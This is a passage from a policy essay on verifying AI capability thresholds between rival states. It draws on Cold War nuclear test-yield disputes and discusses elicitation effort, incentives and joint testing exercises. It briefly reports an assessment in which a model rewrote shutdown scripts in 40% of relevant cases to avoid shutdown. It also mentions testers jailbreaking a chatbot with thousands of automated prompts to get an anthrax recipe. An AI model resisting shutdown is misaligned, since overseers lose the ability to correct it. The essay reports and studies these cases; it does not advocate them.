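CORRTEX inferred the yield from the movement of rock, as seismology did, although the Reagan administration presented it as a direct and more accurate measurement. The result also depended on the analysts' choices. For an American explosion with a known yield of 62 kt, a recording window of 4.5 milliseconds gave estimates from 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110 kt. A narrower window gave an average of 60 kt. The analysts needed experience of similar explosions in similar rock to know which window to use.

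The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Administration witnesses called its report flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it. CORRTEX also required foreign staff at the test site and advance notice of each explosion, so it could not detect secret tests.

Some officials saw this limitation as an advantage. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that opponents of a complete test ban regarded the limits of CORRTEX "as virtues". Time spent on a method that couldn't verify a complete ban would help to delay one. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the institutions responsible for judging verification had a conflict of interest, because they opposed further limits on testing. Neither writer was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of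 Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near Semipalatinsk.

### The joint experiment and the settlement

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each country measure an explosion at the other's site with both CORRTEX and seismic methods. Scientists from the two countries visited each other's sites in January 1988, and the joint experiment took place later that year.

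At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly measured a yield of 155 to 163 kt, above the 150 kt limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, and pointed out that this put the test within the limit by the method the Americans distrusted. The US ambassador to the talks said that the yield was clearly below 150 kt and that neither side had a problem with it. His claim was plausible, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and its readings were therefore compatible with a yield of 140 kt. American officials had been reluctant to accept measurement uncertainty as an explanation when Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit.

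The US government refused to release the yield data from the Soviet half of the experiment, although Soviet officials reportedly had no objection. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which gave outside scientists a partial substitute. They had good recordings from Norway for four of these explosions, and the seismic estimates agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This supports the claim that seismology could be precise, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who doubted the Soviet figures. If the Soviet Union had understated all four yields by the same proportion, the seismic data would have fitted them equally well. An independent measurement at the site was the way to rule this out.

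The United States softened its accusation without formally resolving it. In its February 1990 report, the Bush administration no longer alleged likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Negotiators completed an extensive verification protocol, and the two countries accepted on-site measurement. The Senate consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the protocol was never used to verify a Soviet explosion.

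### How far the comparison with AI holds

The correction for Semipalatinsk played much the same role as the token budget in a test of an AI model. Using 0.2 instead of 0.45 doubled every estimate of a Soviet yield, and more tests or seismometers would not have removed the difference, just as adding tasks doesn't remove the gap between results from two token budgets. In both cases, whether there seemed to be a violation depended on a technical choice that few politicians could assess.

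Expertise was also uneven. The United States had the Nevada data and kept its formula secret, so the Soviet Union could not check the calculation behind the charge. The Soviet Union knew its own yields but could not convince anyone of them. A developer that knows how its model performs would be in a similar position if a rival reported a much higher score and refused to share the test harness behind it. Joint calibration helped with both problems, and testers could adapt it to AI.

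A nuclear explosion's yield doesn't depend on how much effort goes into measuring it, so the correction applied to seismic estimates had a right value that better science could find. An AI model tested with two different token budgets can get two different scores, both of them correct. Calibration could show that two teams get the same result with the same budget, but not which budget the agreement should use. Once the parties fix the test conditions, the comparison with nuclear yields becomes much closer, because the model then has a definite success rate under those conditions for testers to estimate.

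With AI models, the rival usually wants more effort put into elicitation, but in the yield dispute the inspected party also had reason to want more effort. Better seismology lowered the estimates of Soviet yields, and the Soviet Union did propose calibrating both sites. An American official who wanted a finding of violation would have done better with the cruder method.

Outsiders could also take part in the nuclear dispute, which they may not be able to do with AI. Stations around the world recorded seismic waves from Soviet tests without Soviet permission, so American scientists could publicly contradict their own government using data it didn't control. If only a rival's testers have access to a closed model, no independent scientist can repeat their work. However, inspectors can rerun a stored copy of a model years later if the inspected party still lets them, which isn't possible with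 a nuclear test.

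## When the usual preferences weaken or reverse

Better measurement lowered the estimates of Soviet yields, so the Soviet Union had reason to want it. AI developers, by contrast, often want harder tests because they expect to score higher on them. High scores bring customers, investors and national prestige, and a rival that sells competing models may prefer low ones. A high score hurts the inspected party and helps the rival only if somebody will use it to impose a penalty.

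No agreement today penalises high scores, so current disputes about Chinese and American models show what governments and developers want when the main stakes are sales and reputation.

### How far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The model is open-weight, so CAISI could run it on chips it chose, without DeepSeek's help. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put the model about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting the model level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about 2 months old.

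DeepSeek had claimed less than that. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". Other estimates lie between the extremes. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites an index from the research organisation Epoch AI in which open models have stayed roughly 3 to 7 months behind since January 2025. These estimates use different tests, so they needn't agree.

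CAISI took precautions against an unfairly low result. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up.

For tasks that require a model to act, CAISI used one simple harness. CAISI allowed 1M tokens, by its own weighted count, for hacking tasks and for PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. It allowed 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. The GPQA check doesn't rule out this problem, because a model can answer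 science questions without a harness.

These are the scores for V4 Pro and two American models:

| Benchmark | Skill | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | rewriting software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
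| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks but is slightly ahead on the other six, averaging 88% against 87%.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

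p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the inverse of the logit. CAISI then expressed capability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, and software engineering had two. If the weights apply to these nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro did worst made up half of the total weight (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10). They would have made up a third if every benchmark had counted equally.

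Brand and Lambert, who write about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, attribute the size of the gap to the same three benchmarks. They point out that CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These are reasons to doubt the precision of the 8-month estimate, but they don't show that the true gap is smaller.

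Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI and Epoch AI elicit models' capabilities. Both compare models in simple, standardised set-ups, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. Results from the simple set-ups suggest that models can't yet move an application to another programming language, but developers have used models to move a real one, Bun, changing a million lines of code. Brand and Lambert want testers to use the preferred harness for each model and prompts written for it.

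Better elicitation would raise the American scores too, and might widen the gap. The same is true of larger budgets, since AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens on its hacking tasks. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

Each side had a reason to favor its own figure. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report and had a model to promote. The US government was trying to discourage other countries from relying on Chinese models. According to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, a State Department cable that named DeepSeek had told diplomats to warn foreign governments about models derived from American ones. In an earlier release on DeepSeek's models, CAISI put "shortcomings and risks" in the headline and noted that the company was contributing to a rapid rise in the global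 use of Chinese models.

None of this proves bad faith. CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A testing centre that only wanted to discredit the model could have left out both findings.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government is known to have replied directly and publicly to the evaluation. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, so the article suggests that Beijing is happy for foreigners to think Chinese models are strong.

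The dispute over V4 Pro fits the idea that preferences reverse when a score brings prestige, though one case can't establish it. The dispute is weaker evidence about elicitation, because much of the gap came from the choice of benchmarks. A more direct example is Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Kimi K3* that all the model's benchmark scores came from running it at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than similar tests of the leading American models use. One would expect this from a developer that wants a high score, whereas an inspected party under a capability threshold would ask for the opposite.

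### Why a rival might hold back

A real threshold would restore the usual preferences, but a rival might still test less aggressively than it could, for at least four possible reasons. These are inferences, since no known study has measured how much any of them would restrain a government.

**The inspecting party's own models face the same test next.** AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. Any score limit low enough to catch Kimi K3 would also have caught those American models.

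More elicitation effort would not help Washington. Suppose the limit were 85% and every model gained from extra tokens as in the earlier worked example, with b at 0.5. The American models would reach the limit with about 14 times the budget, while Kimi K3 would need about 90,000 times the budget. The formula is only a rough guide here, because ExploitBench gives partial credit. But a state that is ahead has little reason to demand aggressive tests of both sides' models, while a state that is behind has much more.

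The payoffs in the earlier table roughly indicate when this would restrain a rival. The rival gains 1 point from a false alarm about the other state's model and would lose 2 from one about its own. Suppose a harsh test is certain to fail the other state's compliant model and has a probability r of failing the rival's own compliant model. The rival's expected payoff is then 1 − 2r, so it gains from the harsh test only if r is below one half.

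The restraint disappears if the rival can have its own models tested more gently. In 1988, American officials similarly treated an American explosion that appeared to exceed 150 kt more leniently than they had treated Soviet ones. A state with no advanced models of its own has nothing to fear from reciprocity.

**A finding would oblige the inspecting government to act.** Once it announces a violation, its legislature and allies may expect sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement. If it would lose more by responding than the point it gains from a false alarm, it does better not to make the finding. It may even prefer a mild test, so that nobody can later accuse it of ignoring a strong result.

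But a government can often accuse without acting. The Reagan administration alleged "likely" Soviet violations while the United States continued to say it was complying with the same limit. An agreement could remove that option by attaching an automatic penalty to every finding. The inspected party would then lose more from a finding and would probably push harder for weak elicitation.

**Proving a finding can reveal the methods behind it.** To convince other governments of a finding, a rival may have to show them its prompts, harness and transcripts. Suppose its engineers wrote a harness that raised a Chinese model's hacking score from 38% to 62%. Publishing the harness would give China a better hacking tool, and publishing the test questions would spoil them for later tests. CAISI avoided spoiling PortBench by keeping it private, but outsiders then couldn't check the result.

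This discourages accusations more than it discourages testing. A rival could elicit as hard as it liked, keep the result for its intelligence services and say nothing publicly. If it did make an accusation, it might use only methods it could safely reveal, and then the figure it published would be lower than the one it kept private.

**The rival wants the agreement to survive.** An inspected party that expects repeated false accusations may leave. Suppose the agreement is worth half a point a year to the rival, which expects it to last another ten years. The rival would lose 5 points if the agreement ended, so a false alarm that gains it 1 point is worthwhile only if the chance of driving the other state out is below 20%. The Soviet Union kept to the treaty through years of accusations, and a rival that remembered this might think the risk was small. The risk would not restrain a government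 that already wants to leave.

The same motive can make a rival overlook a real violation. In the payoff table, detecting a breach instead of missing it improves the rival's result by 2 points, from −3 to −1. If the agreement were still worth 5 points, the rival would keep quiet whenever it thought the chance of a breakdown was above 40%. An agreement that the other side is breaking is probably worth less, which would raise that threshold. A rival that holds back therefore isn't necessarily a fairer tester, because it may miss more violations as well as raise fewer false alarms.

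### When a developer and its government disagree

The inspected party consists of a state and a developer, which may want different results. The developer receives most of the money from a high score, while the state is held responsible for a breach of the agreement.

Take the model that scores 38% in a weak test and 62% in a strong one, with a threshold of 50%. Suppose that each extra percentage point is worth 0.1 to the developer in sales and 0.05 to its government in prestige, and that a finding of violation costs the developer 1 and the government 3. The strong test then changes their positions as follows:

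| | Gain from 24 extra points | Cost of a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +2.4 | −1 | +1.4 |
| Government | +1.2 | −3 | −1.8 |

The developer wants the strong test and its government wants the weak one. If the government could choose the score, it would choose 49%, the highest whole-number score that still passes. That score would be worth 0.55 to the government. The developer would still prefer 62%, because 49% would be worth only 1.1 to it. One score just below a threshold would prove nothing, since an honest test can produce it. A cluster of such scores from many models would be more suspicious.

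A company promoting its models could embarrass its government. In its September 2026 paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek advertises a new best result among open-source models on cybersecurity tasks. If an agreement set a threshold for hacking capability, a rival could quote that claim against China.

A developer's own interests can also conflict. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers a later version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI, which runs a platform in China for monitoring the risks of advanced models, found the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested, including hacking. A developer that wants regulators and customers to see its model as safe would welcome this result. The same company could therefore benefit from a high hacking score for one model and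 a low score for another within about two months.

There is no sign that DeepSeek weakened the assessment. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no power to change the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. Some findings were unflattering. Without extra guardrails, for example, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down, although Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised that this was a test. However, the testers had only black-box access, so they could not assess what an attacker might achieve by fine-tuning the model, which is a serious gap for an open-weight model.

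The disagreement can also be reversed. A government might want other states to believe that its AI is formidable, while the developer prefers a low score to avoid domestic restrictions. Government departments may also disagree with each other, as the weapons scientists at Livermore and the Reagan administration did over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

Inspectors can make use of these splits. If a developer has told its customers that a model solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks, its government can't easily persuade anyone that 38% is the best the model can do. Sales material would then partly make up for a weak test. A government with enough control over its developers could stop them from publishing such figures, but if companies that used to advertise their models' hacking ability suddenly stopped, inspectors would learn something from that too.

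### Predicting what each party will want

The examples suggest that a party's preference depends on which decision the result will feed into, so nationality alone is a poor way to predict it. A party will want more elicitation effort if a higher score would make that decision better for it, and less if a higher score would make the decision worse.

American reactions to Chinese models illustrate this. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working, which a low score for V4 Pro supports. According to NDTV, White House adviser David Sacks responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States could not afford to slow its AI development with excessive regulation, an argument that a high score for a Chinese model supports. Even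 if both men are sincere, the rule predicts which test result each would rather cite.

Applied to the main uses of a test, the rule gives these predictions:

| What the result is for | Developer | Developer's government | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| selling the model | high | high | low |
| showing that the rival's export controls work | high | high | low |
| arguing against regulation in the rival's country | high | high | high |
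| choosing the model's safeguards | accurate | accurate | little at stake |
| enforcing a capability threshold | low, unless sales outweigh the penalty | low | high, unless it has reason to hold back |

When one result serves several purposes, a party's largest stake should determine whether it prefers a high or a low score. A government that enjoys the prestige of a high score today may regret it once a threshold applies. If states agreed on a hacking threshold, this rule implies that claims like DeepSeek's record on cybersecurity tasks would soon disappear from technical reports, even if the models kept improving.

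## What unequal expertise does to each protocol

A government that wants a high score from a rival's model still needs people who can get one, and states differ widely in how well they can do this. Even two honest teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one is better at elicitation.

### What skilled testers have

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four AISI specialists tested a chatbot that refused to help them make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time. A less experienced team would probably have recorded a refusal in both cases.

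Experience matters just as much once a model cooperates. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that performance increasingly depends on the harness, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out a model's highest capabilities. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was flawed. Computing adds to the cost, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

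Good testers also have tasks that no developer has seen. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold hazardous data sets, partly to keep the answers out of training data. The United States keeps some tests completely secret. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, and an executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for hacking.

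A large stock of private tasks makes elicitation more reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to refine their prompts on roughly 70–80% of their tasks and report the score on the remaining 20–30%. A state with 200 private tasks would report a score on 40 to 60 of them. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 points, twice what it would be with all 200. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a state with 5,000 tasks could refine its prompts thoroughly and still have thousands left for scoring.

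Testers also do better if they know the particular model. Its developer usually knows it best. OpenAI, for example, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings. Even AISI lacks much of this knowledge, because the leading companies don't tell it how they train their models.

### How unevenly states are equipped

The largest government testing body with available figures is Britain's AISI, although the most advanced AI companies are American. The New York Times reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees, while AISI claims more than 100 technical staff alone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of CAISI, its US counterpart, and its staff at more than three times. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, give annual budgets of nearly $90 million for AISI and $15 million for CAISI.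 IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the US government's AI Action Plan.

The difference in skill may be smaller than the budgets suggest. Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is a rough measure, since the companies decide what to list and skill at breaking safeguards may not carry over to other kinds of elicitation.

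China has no single equivalent of either body. Asia Society describes China's closest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a network that does not test models, although several of its members do. Chinese regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before a launch, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules do not give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory. Asia Society also says that Chinese testing bodies do not seem to have the links with security agencies that allow CAISI to take part in classified tests.

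This may be a weakness of organisation more than skill. Asia Society finds that the deepest expertise in both countries is in small teams at the leading laboratories. Lee and Hedlin note that the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, so it could probably borrow testers from DeepSeek or Moonshot if it needed them for an agreement.

A state without laboratories has no laboratory staff to borrow. It could turn to academic research, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows that this would be a poor substitute. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that evaluated language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one then available by more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that gave their test date, so its exact size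 is uncertain. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A government that relied on this literature would mostly read about outdated models and often could not repeat the tests.

### What happened when several governments ran the same tests

The international network has held three joint testing exercises. They come closer than any other public evidence to showing how much government teams differ, although the network designed them to improve methods, not to rank the teams.

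Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The teams' results can be compared on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test that includes questions with no answer). The SQuAD2.0 score is F1, which combines precision and completeness.

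| Team | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, yet their first results were more than 6 points apart. The teams shared code and transcripts and found the cause in how their software read the model's answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. With a threshold of 95%, Singapore would have passed the model before the correction and failed it afterwards. The three teams met every week and wanted to agree, whereas rivals in a dispute might refuse to show each other their code.

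A threshold of 80% on SQuAD2.0 would also have split the teams, with the Americans finding a violation and the other two passing the model. The American and British margins of error were both below half a point, so chance does not explain the gap of more than 9 points between them. But the teams had varied their prompts on purpose, and the Americans had spent extra time on theirs. The gap therefore measures a difference in elicitation effort and does not show how the teams would compare if they all tried equally hard.

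Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. All nine also took part in the third exercise. The United States is not listed for either exercise, and China is not a member of the network.

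The third exercise provides the best evidence that differences in method can be harmless. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams tested two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode, starting from a common set-up and changing one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect overall, and raising the token limit from 2.5M to 5M produced hardly any extra successes. If anything, more elaborate prompts did slightly worse. One model averaged 67.5% on Intercode with the plain prompt and 62–63% with the alternatives.

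These results count against the idea that every technical choice changes a score. They are weaker evidence about unequal skill, because the teams shared a set-up from the start. The models were also too weak to gain much from better elicitation on Cybench, where they solved only about a tenth of the tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that a low token limit could still lead to under-elicitation of more capable models, and AISI's later tests found that it did.

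The scoring rule would have mattered even in this exercise. Each model had ten attempts at each of 79 Intercode tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a rule that counted the best of ten would have credited it with all 45. Bugs in the test environment could also have lowered the scores, since the models ran into them on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed.

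The two accounts of the exercise differ on the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues write that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, while UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. The longer account is probably right, because it gives a likely reason for the difference, which is that Model F had other settings that limited its randomness. The error is harmless in a research summary, but in a treaty annex it could set the wrong temperature for one state's model.

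Governments also divided the work by skill. Only teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests, while teams from Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and South Korea analysed transcripts. In the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of personal information, Kenya wrote new tasks and several countries supplied translations and native speakers. So a state that is weak at building harnesses can still have expertise that the leading states lack.

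### Fairness and credibility

An agreement between unequal states needs a test that is both fair and credible. A test is fair if similar models get similar verdicts, regardless of who owns or tests them. It is credible if a party that did not run it has reason to believe the result. A secret American test that treated every model alike would be fair, but China would have no reason to believe the result. Even a public test that anyone could repeat might favor one country's models.

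In an invented example, State A has many experienced testers and State B has few. The states own identical models, and their agreement sets a threshold of 50% on a set of hacking tasks. With a plain prompt and no special harness, either model scores 27% (log-odds of −1). When testers may use any method, A's add 1.5 to the log-odds of either model, raising its score to 62%, and B's add 0.5, raising it to 38%.

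### A fixed protocol written by the experts

Suppose that a fixed reference protocol adds 0.75 to the log-odds. Both models then score 44% and pass, whichever state runs the test. B can also repeat A's test. At the prices AISI paid for its hacking tests, 200 tasks with a limit of a million tokens each would cost well under $1,000. Being able to repeat the test at such a low cost is the main attraction of a fixed protocol for a state with few experts, provided it can get access to the model.

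Running the protocol correctly still takes some skill, as the dispute over GSM8K shows. NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This check would be much less useful under a capability threshold, because the inspected party might have published a low score on purpose.

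B's greater difficulty is that A's experts would probably write the protocol. The network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, and refers testers to AISI for details of elicitation. In February 2026 CAISI wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". That is not improper, and the guidance is too general to favour anyone's models. But a treaty protocol would have to specify every prompt, tool and time limit, and B might not see what effect each choice would have.

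Under a capability threshold, A gains if the test suits B's model, whereas on a public leaderboard a company gains if the test suits its own. A could not arrange this if the models were identical, because anything that helped one would help the other. Suppose instead that the best testers could get equal performance from both models, but each developer has trained its model to work in a different harness. A's experts propose a harness close to the one B's developer uses. The protocol now adds 1.25 to the log-odds of B's model and still adds 0.75 to those of A's, so B's model scores 56% and fails while A's scores 44% and passes. B can confirm both scores by repeating the tests, but it would still be right to call the verdicts unfair, because the harness suits its model better than A's.

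NAAIMES makes a related point about ordinary testing. Testers should always score every model by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Finding out what a model is capable of requires conditions that suit that model, so identical prompts can draw out more of some models' capabilities than others'.

A could also benefit without influencing the drafting. Its engineers would recognise what the finished protocol left out, such as a way to condense long conversations, and could then train A's next model to rely on that feature. They would have an innocent reason to do so, because the feature makes the product better. B's developer could do the same, but would first have to discover which omissions matter.

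Fixed protocols also go out of date. If better methods add 0.5 to the log-odds each year, then after two years A's testers could get 82% from a stored copy of the model that the protocol still scores at 44%. IFP expects government tests to run for many years before they need major updates. That may be true of the tasks, though the network's members acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks in their pilot were probably already too easy to distinguish good models. Prompts and harnesses probably need updating much sooner. When the parties update them, B has to rely on A's experts again, and a state that wants to keep a lenient protocol can refuse to agree to the update.

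### Maximal elicitation by unequal testers

Maximal elicitation has no written list of methods that a party could exploit, and its results come closer to what a determined army or criminal group could get from a model. But in the example, A's testers get 62% from B's model and report a violation, while B's testers get 38% from A's identical model and pass it.

The models are identical, so one of these verdicts must be wrong, and which one depends on how much effort the parties intended. Either way, A keeps its model and B may lose an identical one.

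The four arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | A's model | B's model | Like verdicts for like models? | Can B check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed protocol that suits both models equally | 44%, pass | 44%, pass | yes | yes |
| fixed protocol that suits B's model better | 44%, pass | 56%, violation | no | the scores, but not the choice of harness |
| maximal elicitation, each state tests the other's model | 38%, pass | 62%, violation | no | no |
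| maximal elicitation, A's experts test both models | 62%, violation | 62%, violation | yes | no |

The fixed protocol that suits both models equally is fair and credible, but it could be inaccurate. If the parties meant the models to be judged under the best possible elicitation, the protocol passes two models that should fail. When A's experts test both models, the verdicts are fair only if those experts are willing to fail their own country's model, and B cannot tell whether they tried equally hard on both.

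If each state tests the other's model, the state with more skill at elicitation may also build more capable models. B must keep its models below log-odds of −1.5 with a plain prompt, because A's testers will add 1.5. A can go up to −0.5. If A's engineers did the elicitation, the best model that A can get past B's testers would score almost 73%, while the best that B can get past A's testers would score just under 50%. A state could support maximal elicitation for this advantage alone and still truthfully describe its position as a demand for rigour.

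B could make up for some of its missing skill with more compute. In the earlier formula with b at 0.5, raising the log-odds by 1 takes a hundred times as many tokens. If A tested with 10 million tokens per task, B would need 1 billion to close a gap of that size, which nearly any government could afford. But no affordable number of tokens would make up for lacking a harness as good as Naptime, and A could always use more tokens too.

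B's weak testers also leave it unsure whether A's model has the forbidden skill, even after the model passes. Suppose they succeed 20% of the time with a model that has the skill and 2% of the time with one that lacks it. If B starts with a 50% probability that A's model has the skill, an unsuccessful test lowers that only to 45%. Testers who succeeded 90% of the time with a model that has the skill would have lowered it to 9%.

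The same arithmetic applies when A accuses B. B's testers try to reproduce the finding and fail, but they would probably have failed even if the finding were correct. A third state that started at 50% would still put the probability that B's model has the skill at 45%. If A published its transcripts, B could at least confirm that a success was genuine. But A might keep them secret to protect its methods, and B would then have to deny a charge it could not examine.

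Unequal access to models adds to the imbalance between the United States and China. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can practise on them for months, while the leading American models are closed. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Openness gives China one advantage in a dispute, because any skilled team could check an American accusation about an open-weight model, while nobody outside the United States could check one about a closed American model without the developer's consent.

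### A neutral inspectorate with borrowed experts

If one inspectorate tested every model, no verdict would depend on which state had the better testers. Smaller states would also gain access to expertise they could not build alone. Finding staff for the inspectorate would be harder than funding it. If its budget matched AISI's, at nearly $90 million a year, ten parties could each pay $9 million, less than the United States now spends on CAISI.

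AISI is the best existing model for such a body, and it recruits from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The head of one of its teams of attackers is an American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty".

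That is evidence that a public body can attract first-rate testers at public salaries. But such postings are temporary, and an inspector who hopes to return to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A treaty inspectorate might also find it harder to recruit, because people who accept lower pay to serve their own or an allied government may be less willing to do so for an organisation that could rule against their country.

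Ties to AI companies already cause trouble within a single state. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. In the United States, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. If a previous job at an American company can disqualify an American from a post in the US government, China could easily object to a whole team of people who had worked at such companies.

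Inspectors from A's laboratories might be biased against A's model, contrary to what Beijing expects. Suppose they add 0.75 to the log-odds of any model, and a further 0.5 for models like the ones they used to build. If they work honestly, A's model scores 56% and fails, while B's identical model scores 44% and passes. If they withhold their special knowledge, both models score 44%. That result would look even-handed, so outsiders would have no reason to suspect that anyone had held back.

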